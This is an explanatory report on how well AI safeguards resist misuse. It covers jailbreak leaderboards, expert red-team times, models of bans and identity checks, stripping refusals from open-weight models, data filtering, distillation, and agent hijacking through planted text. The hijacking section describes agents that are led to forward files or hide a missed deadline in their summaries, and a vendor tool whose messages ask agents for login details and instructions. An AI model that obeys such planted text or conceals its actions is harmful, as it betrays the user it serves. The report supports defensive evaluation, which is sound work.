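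### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from the same four companies, which makes its results easier to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) split jailbreaks, most of them publicly known, into 67 building blocks that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 put together by an experienced tester. The full test set contained 360 harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

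The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas. An attacker can reuse such a jailbreak throughout a project, while a lucky answer to one question may be of little use. The researchers also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search with their tools. They found none for the two strongest models, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a minimum cost for those instead.

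| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24. These sums measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools and are not necessarily market prices. The counts for the weaker models are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers found but counted only about 2% of the failures as successes.

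Finding no successful attacks in a sample doesn't show that none exist. If three in every 1,000 of the 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 working combinations, but a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's replies to improve the next attempt, because of the cost. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI therefore presents its standard as a minimum that a secure model should meet, and doesn't certify the models that meet it.

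GAO could succeed where FAR.AI failed partly because GAO needed only one plan on one subject, while FAR.AI needed a method that worked on most requests in a whole field. A person working on one problem for several hours can also change approach after each refusal, which FAR.AI's prepared attacks couldn't do. GAO and FAR.AI may also have tested different model versions, although FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models.

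Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. Ten of the expert-designed attacks were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas. FAR.AI thinks these weaknesses can be fixed, because other developers already use defences against every kind of attack that worked. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defending models against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

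But an attacker can choose which model to use. If any of the four would do the job, the relevant price is $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safeguards. Strong safeguards on one model therefore mainly prevent misuse of capabilities that its less protected rivals lack.

### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took over seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests involved biological misuse, one of the areas developers defend most heavily. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate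 as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards depends a great deal on what the attacker wants. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to test them, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Times also varied between providers, with some of their latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

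In the most recent result, the red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). Six months earlier, Davies had said that getting past safeguards took around 10 minutes for harmful requests outside biology, so OpenAI may have extended its stronger protection to cyberattacks. The comparison is loose, because the two figures may be for different models and the 10-minute figure covers several kinds of request.

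UK AISI was still finding ways past safeguards in later testing. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked during long agent tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's result of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol came after those fixes, from a search that excluded adaptive attacks.

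An ordinary criminal would probably need much longer than UK AISI to break a hosted model's safeguards. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, and it has had help that outsiders don't get. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI let it use unreleased versions and read the reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some enforcement, so the time the institute took excludes much of the delay that account bans would cause.

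In some ways, the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak overstates the protection that safeguards provide. Others can reuse a jailbreak once somebody has found it, and computers can do part of the search. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with a similar tool would depend more on computing power than on expert time.

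None of these figures is specific to propaganda. Timm and colleagues argue that if safeguards fail against weapons and hacking requests, where developers have made the most effort, they are likely to be weak elsewhere too. UK AISI suggests a subject is easier to safeguard when it has few harmless uses. Political writing has many, so safeguards against propaganda are probably closer to the 10-minute end of the range.

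### Which safeguards do the work

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. When UK AISI used data from a public competition to compare models' scores on a standard ability test with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes recent progress in safeguards to companies' investment in safety training, real-time monitors and quick fixes for jailbreaks.

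It is harder to say how much each of these contributes, but tests of GPT-5.6 Sol offer some evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the outside safeguards removed, Sol refused about 6% of jailbreak attempts seeking high-risk biological help and 59% of those seeking help with cyberattacks. Yet none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal against Sol with its safeguards running. The monitors around the model probably explain part of the difference. However, OpenAI had its attacking programs write prompts that would beat its earlier models, so Sol may have faced harder attacks in OpenAI's test than in FAR.AI's.

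If monitors provided much of Sol's protection, that supports the view that misuse depends on deployment. But refusals have since improved. On the same prompts, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 97% of the biological attempts and about 92% of the cyber ones. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to spot familiar attacks. Training can evidently improve refusals far more than the earlier scores suggested.

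OpenAI doesn't consider jailbreaks a solved problem. Four private testing companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they were told which safeguard had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it had to add protections against them. It also thinks any model of this kind will probably have some universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

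Astra's stricter safeguards made it somewhat less useful to legitimate users. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, it refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66% for Sol. But it allowed only 95% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

OpenAI reduces this drawback for approved security professionals by loosening the safeguards through Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under the more permissive ones. Someone who steals an approved account or gets one under false pretences could therefore obtain most of that help without a jailbreak. OpenAI plans for compromised accounts and requires extra login security from individual members who use the permissive version.

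### Refusals, bans and identity checks together

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these safeguards depend on each other. Suppose an attacker keeps trying to get a harmful answer from a hosted model. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability *q*.

An attempt can end in success, with chance *p*, or in a ban, with chance (1 − *p*)*q*. If neither happens, the attacker is back where they started and tries again. Only the first two outcomes matter in the end, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is

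*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Let *p* be 8%, the rate at which the US models complied in CAISI's 2025 test, and let *q* be 20%. The chance of success is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.2), or about 30%. If an attacker can open a new account after each ban, the chance that at least one of ten accounts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If better refusals and filters reduce *p* to 1%, the chance falls to about 5% with one account and 39% with ten.

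Refusals alone only delay this attacker. If *q* is zero, as it is for someone running a downloaded model, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, however small *p* is. Bans do little when the model rarely refuses. At the 94% rate that CAISI found for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the attacker would succeed before being banned about 99% of the time, because so few attempts would fail and risk a ban.

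Identity checks limit how many accounts the attacker can get. The next table starts from the case with ten accounts and changes three things, first one at a time and then all together.

| Case | Success per attempt (*p*) | Ban per failed attempt (*q*) | Accounts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8% | 20% | 10 | 97% |
| Better refusals and filters | 1% | 20% | 10 | 39% |
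| Better monitoring | 8% | 50% | 10 | 80% |
| Stricter identity checks | 8% | 20% | 2 | 51% |
| All three | 1% | 50% | 2 | 4% |

No single improvement brings the chance below 39%, but together they bring it down to 4%. Combining improvements also raises an attacker's costs. An attacker who can always buy another account needs 3.3 accounts on average at the starting point, and about 50 if *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%. If identity checks also raise the price of a usable account from $10 to $500, the average bill goes from about $33 to about $25,000. That would put off most petty criminals, but an intelligence service could easily afford it.

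### When attempts aren't independent

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Real attempts are related, sometimes in ways that help the provider. An average success rate of 8% could mean that eight attackers in 100 have a jailbreak that always works and the other 92 always fail. In that case, an attacker picked at random has an 8% chance of success with either one account or ten, not the 97% calculated for ten.

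If all ten accounts share a payment card or a pattern of requests, the provider may ban them together, which leaves the attacker with little more than the 30% chance that one account gives. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so a suspicious failure can lower *p* for that account's later attempts even without a ban.

Other connections favour the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, so *p* rises over time, and it jumps if they find a universal jailbreak. If a project needed five harmful answers and each success were independent, the chance of getting all five from one account before a ban would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. With a universal jailbreak, the first success makes the other four much easier to get, so the chance could be close to the original 30%. OpenAI relies on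 the difference between getting one harmful answer and getting many in its plans for biological misuse. It worries less about a single answer because it expects a would-be attacker to need repeated help with many steps.

An attacker could also develop a jailbreak on a poorly monitored model and use only the finished version on a better monitored one. The second provider would then have few or no failed attempts to notice. Timm and colleagues found techniques that worked across subjects on both Grok and Gemini, which suggests that this is possible.

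Safeguards may fail together. If a model's refusals and an outside filter each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both. If the same disguise fools both, up to 10% could get past. OpenAI says it trains Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from its filters to make such shared failures less likely. UK AISI warns that a very capable model may be easier to attack if its monitor is much weaker, because the attacker can write in a language or code that the model understands and the monitor doesn't.

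## What remains when model weights are public

An attacker who downloads a model can try as many jailbreaks as they like, because no provider can ban them. They may not need jailbreaks, since they can also alter the model so that it stops refusing. Open-weight models therefore challenge both main positions in this dispute. People who blame weak alignment want developers to train stronger refusals, but a downloader can remove them. Providers also can't vet and monitor users, as people who blame deployment want, when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

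UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes this loss as permanent, so the developer can act only before publication, by choosing what the model learns and whether and when to release the weights.

### Removing refusals

Removing refusals would be less of a worry if it also ruined the model's other abilities. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) measured the damage from two methods on six small models, each with 4 to 14 billion weights. One method trains the model further on a set of examples, 2% of which are harmful. The other needs no training and edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to refusals.

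Further training reduced the models' general ability by 13% on average across tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, compared with 2% for editing the weights. When the models summarised long discussions, further training also raised the share of summaries with factual errors by 41 percentage points, while editing the weights slightly lowered it.

Neither method removed refusals completely. Editing cut one Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 10%, but another model's only from 81% to 71%. Each method worked better on three of the six models. These limits offer little protection, because an attacker with the weights can try both methods and keep whichever version works best.

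The cyberattack results suggest that many refusals gave little protection even before the weights were edited. Before Halloran edited it, the same Llama model refused 98% of requests in a general test of harmful requests, but gave useful help with 98% of requests in a separate cyberattack test. The six unedited models helped with between 59% and 98% of the cyberattack requests, as judged by another AI model. Editing the weights raised the rate for all six, although some were already close to 100%.

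Halloran also found that further training on ordinary, harmless examples restored some of the model's lost refusals. This could help a company that wants to build on a stripped model, but an attacker would skip it. It is unclear how well these results apply to the largest open-weight models, which have about 200 times as many weights as the largest one in the study. Size doesn't seem to be a great obstacle, though, since the House committees estimate that a few thousand dollars of computing would strip the safeguards from a recent Chinese model.

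### What GLM-5.2 refuses

According to CAISI, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. It was also better at refusing harmful requests than its Chinese rivals. CAISI sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed.

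CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building exploits for known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tasks were not framed as overtly malicious, and the model never refused, even though each task could run to 300 messages. Its refusals evidently depended more on the stated purpose than on the work. Narayanan and Kapoor described this problem, and an attacker can take advantage of it by not stating the purpose.

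Someone who hosts GLM-5.2 doesn't need to jailbreak it, because they can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore calls its results a "lower bound" on how easily people can misuse the model, since it tested only misuse through prompts. Zhipu's work on jailbreaks may still stop a casual user who types a malicious request into a copy hosted by someone else. The model's resistance to hijacking is more durable, because hijacking harms the person running the model, who therefore has good reason to keep that protection.

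### Kimi K3 in a simulated attack

A compliant model is dangerous only if it is good enough at the task. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot, shortly before the company published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive work.

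One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, starting after the intruder had got in. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most successful American models did so in six and seven.

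The other test used 41 flaws in V8. Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

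These comparisons measure the models' capabilities, but a stranger might not be able to use all of them. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. Those safeguards can make a large difference, as they did when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on exploit tasks. An attacker without an approved account might therefore get more help from a weaker model that never refuses. But even if Kimi K3 had never refused, it couldn't have given the attacker full code execution in the V8 test.

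Someone running a downloaded model can keep repeating an attack that succeeded only once in ten attempts. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and 22 runs have a 90% chance. The true rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten is statistically compatible with rates from under 1% to about 45%. On a real network, failed attempts might also alert the defenders. The simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

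### How far open models lag

The lag between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones limits how long access controls can help. If vetted defenders get a model in January and an open-weight model matches it eight months later, the restrictions protect them until September at most. They have less time if somebody jailbreaks, steals or copies the restricted model first.

To measure the lag, CAISI treats models like students taking the same exam. It gives each model an ability score *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

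1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)).

On CAISI's scale, a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and each additional 400 points multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

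DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, so its estimate is harder for a developer to influence. The size of the gap also depends on which abilities are compared. UK AISI looked only at hacking. Barry did too, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index and counted back from the day each model's weights became public.

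| Source | Open-weight model | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the lag had narrowed by mid-2026. Raschka measures the short lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the first publicly available proprietary model with the same score, but notes that developers may have had equally good private models earlier. Defenders also get that extra time if a developer shares such a model with them before its public release.

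How much the lag helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. If they fixed half of the remaining flaws every three months, 63% would still be open after a two-month lag, 31% after five months and 16% after eight. But defenders have often been much slower. Five months after Project Glasswing began, only about 9% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported had a confirmed fix. At that rate, about 86% would still be open after eight months, so a few months more or less would make little difference.

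The lag matters less for propaganda than for hacking. An attacker needs a very capable model to break into a well-defended network, but an older model running on a propagandist's own computer can already write fluent posts.

### Filtering out the hacking data

Filtering the training data is the only safeguard in the model itself that a downloader can't easily remove, because teaching the model the filtered-out material takes suitable data and more skill than removing refusals.

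Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, an unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

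That 9.5-point reduction from filtering is real, but the model's other improvements were much larger. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score on the same test as 33.3%. Moonshot raised that score by nearly 48 points in about three months, despite the filtering. Much of hacking consists of understanding code and working patiently through a long task, and Moonshot was trying to improve both.

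Independent tests in December confirmed how capable the filtered model was. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's three new simulated networks, which were harder to attack than the earlier simulation and had protections such as real-time antivirus software. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* (2026). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the results show that filtering had not kept Kimi K3.1 Pro far below the frontier of June 2026.

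*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so the testers didn't have to jailbreak or modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. At that price, attacking targets worth only a few hundred dollars could be profitable, though the figure comes from a simulation and real defenders might be harder to beat.

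Moonshot published the weights on November 4, just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its trusted partners. That is close to the earlier estimates, and UK AISI judges that the lag has broadly held. Moonshot's model seems to be further behind in hacking than in general abilities, where it was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. Filtering may explain part of the difference, but the two figures come from different tests.

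Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak standard if the frontier includes hosted models. A developer that always stayed five months behind the best hosted model would meet it while repeatedly making public the abilities that others had restricted. Comparing only with other open-weight models would be stricter, but Moonshot could point out that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

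Outsiders may also struggle to check what a developer has filtered out of a model's training data. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal that data, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that the rest of the model's development can remain opaque. Testers can evaluate the filtered model, as UK AISI did, but they need the unfiltered version to measure the filtering's effect.

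### Copying hosted models through their answers

Access controls can also fail indirectly, through distillation, in which someone trains another model on a hosted model's answers. Anthropic says it has found unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic also counted more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot over the same months, and over 12 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

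The companies mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out these steps, then used them to train its Qwen models. Identity checks and bans did little to stop the companies. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another group.

Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model, meaning one trained on another model's outputs, can gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. This can happen because general reasoning helps with almost any task. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it, so once that model's developer publishes its weights, restrictions on Claude no longer protect against misuse of the copied abilities.

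Strong safeguards can still make copying harder. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable, but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It turned to another American company's leading model and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. As with jailbreaks, one company's safeguards help less when a competitor's are easier to get past. Anthropic found no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not available to the general public. Restricting access may have protected them better than refusals alone would have.

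If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, that could help explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of this kind of copying, called distillation, and argues that the hacking results fit the accusation. Fable passes high-risk requests to another model, so its answers would be a poor source of advanced hacking skills. But Moonshot could have produced the same pattern by concentrating on other abilities.

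Anthropic competes with all these companies and has an interest in stricter controls on them. Its figures come from its own records, and outsiders can't easily check which company was behind a fraudulent account. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model learned from them, so nobody can tell from these figures by how many months copying shortens the lag.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if they came from their own models. Someone testing a model through its developer's website therefore can't always be sure which model answered. Running the downloaded weights, as CAISI does, avoids this problem.

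Anthropic's countermeasures include filters that look for signs of copying and identity checks for suspicious accounts. Claude also now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training other models. All of these measures depend on controlling access to the original model. Even people mainly worried about open weights have reason to value access controls, since slower copying could mean open-weight models take longer to catch up.

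### What openness offers

Publishing the weights also has benefits, including some for defenders. According to UK AISI, users can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work and rely on a version that nobody will change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, requires access to the weights.

Running a model privately matters most to defenders who can't accept the terms of a hosted one. A bank that doesn't want its code in another company's logs can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers. Moonshot says open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their software, including older systems that receive little attention. The model will attack any network it is given, which makes it useful both to hospitals testing their own defences and to criminals.

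Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. For tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI put the average cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6, based on the developers' advertised prices, though real costs may differ. On the tasks shared by DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost $0.28 and Opus cost $12.50. Lower prices help both a small utility with no security budget and a criminal who wants to try thousands of targets. Who gains more depends largely on whether the utility has anyone with the time to run the model and fix what it finds.

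Developers can't take back model weights once they release them, so any outside safety test has to happen before release. Semafor reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but suggested testing all powerful models. China is considering export controls instead. AsiaOne reports that draft rules from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether such rules would cover a general-purpose model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can find and exploit vulnerabilities even though its developer tried to weaken both abilities.

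## AI agents hijacked by third parties

In agent hijacking, an outsider plants text where somebody else's AI agent will read it, and the agent acts on that text with its user's permissions. The attack does not require the user to be malicious.

### How an agent mistakes text for orders

Suppose an official asks an agent to read the morning's email and list anything urgent. The program that runs the agent sends the model one text containing the developer's instructions, the official's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command to open the inbox. The program fetches the emails and adds them to the same text, and the model uses all of it to choose its next step.

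One of the emails comes from a stranger and contains a sentence worded like a new assignment. The model is trained to follow instructions, and no firm boundary separates the official's words from the stranger's. If the model treats the sentence as part of its job, it might send the program a command to forward a file. The program would do so, because the official's account has permission.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as the latest form of an old security problem. Conventional software can usually keep instructions and data apart. A language model's developer can label outside text as data and train the model to respect the label, but the training sometimes fails. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program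 tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them.

Planted text can also work better than a direct request. In a 2025 competition with 22 models, participants' attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when they used planted text and 7.8% when they prompted the model directly, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

Checking the user's identity doesn't prevent hijacking, because the user is genuine. The attacker may not have an account that the provider could vet or ban, and any theft by the hijacked agent appears in the logs as ordinary work for a real customer. Vetting could even make users better targets if it gives their agents a more permissive model.

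Checking where a text came from isn't enough either. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages written for AI agents (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). The messages asked for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and instructions. The connection carried a valid certificate, which suggests the text came from Alibaba's own systems. Alibaba said the messages were a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied.

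### The 13-model competition

In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan partnered with AI developers, CAISI and UK AISI to host a public competition in hijacking agents. CAISI reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%.

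Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. Participants could write text in one place that an outsider might control, and had to use it to make the agent do something harmful. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide this in its final reply. In one example, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

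Hijacking attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

A model's family and training predicted its resistance to attacks better than its general ability did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all 13 models, the more capable ones were slightly more resistant, though the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Within the Claude family, more capable models were more resistant. *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, also found that newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer. Its attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano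 in 8.4%.

Dziemian and colleagues then took attacks that had worked on one model in the competition and tried them on others. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time, depending on the model, while none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a target uses therefore has good reason to practise on the most resistant one.

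The competition's success rates are a poor guide to how often real attacks would work. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked for the providers' external filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

A real attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Some situations must therefore have been much harder to exploit than others, so persistence helps an attacker a great deal but doesn't guarantee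 success.

### Why old attacks make poor tests

In January 2025, CAISI published an experiment on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks against that model and tested them on tasks they had not used during development. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three simulated settings they were not designed for.

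The model was the same in both measurements. The 11% showed how well it resisted attacks that were already known when Anthropic released it, and the 81% showed what a few skilled people could do after studying it. A low score on old attacks may mean only that the developer has dealt with those attacks, so a government that buys an agent because of such a score could badly underestimate the threat from a hostile intelligence service.

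CAISI also found that average success rates can be misleading because they combine tasks that differ in severity. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to running a malicious program that could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Running the malicious program was among the tasks that often succeeded.

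Gray Swan has repeated its competition to try to keep its test current, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. Even so, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

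Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether developers had solved the problem of hijacking. They built an automated attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and allowed it up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each did so in one.

The attacker's strength made a large difference. The next table gives the share of scenarios in which each model withstood the first 150 attempts, by attacking model.

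| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have looked immune if tested only with the weaker attacker. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but GLM-5.2's successor did not have this advantage in this test.

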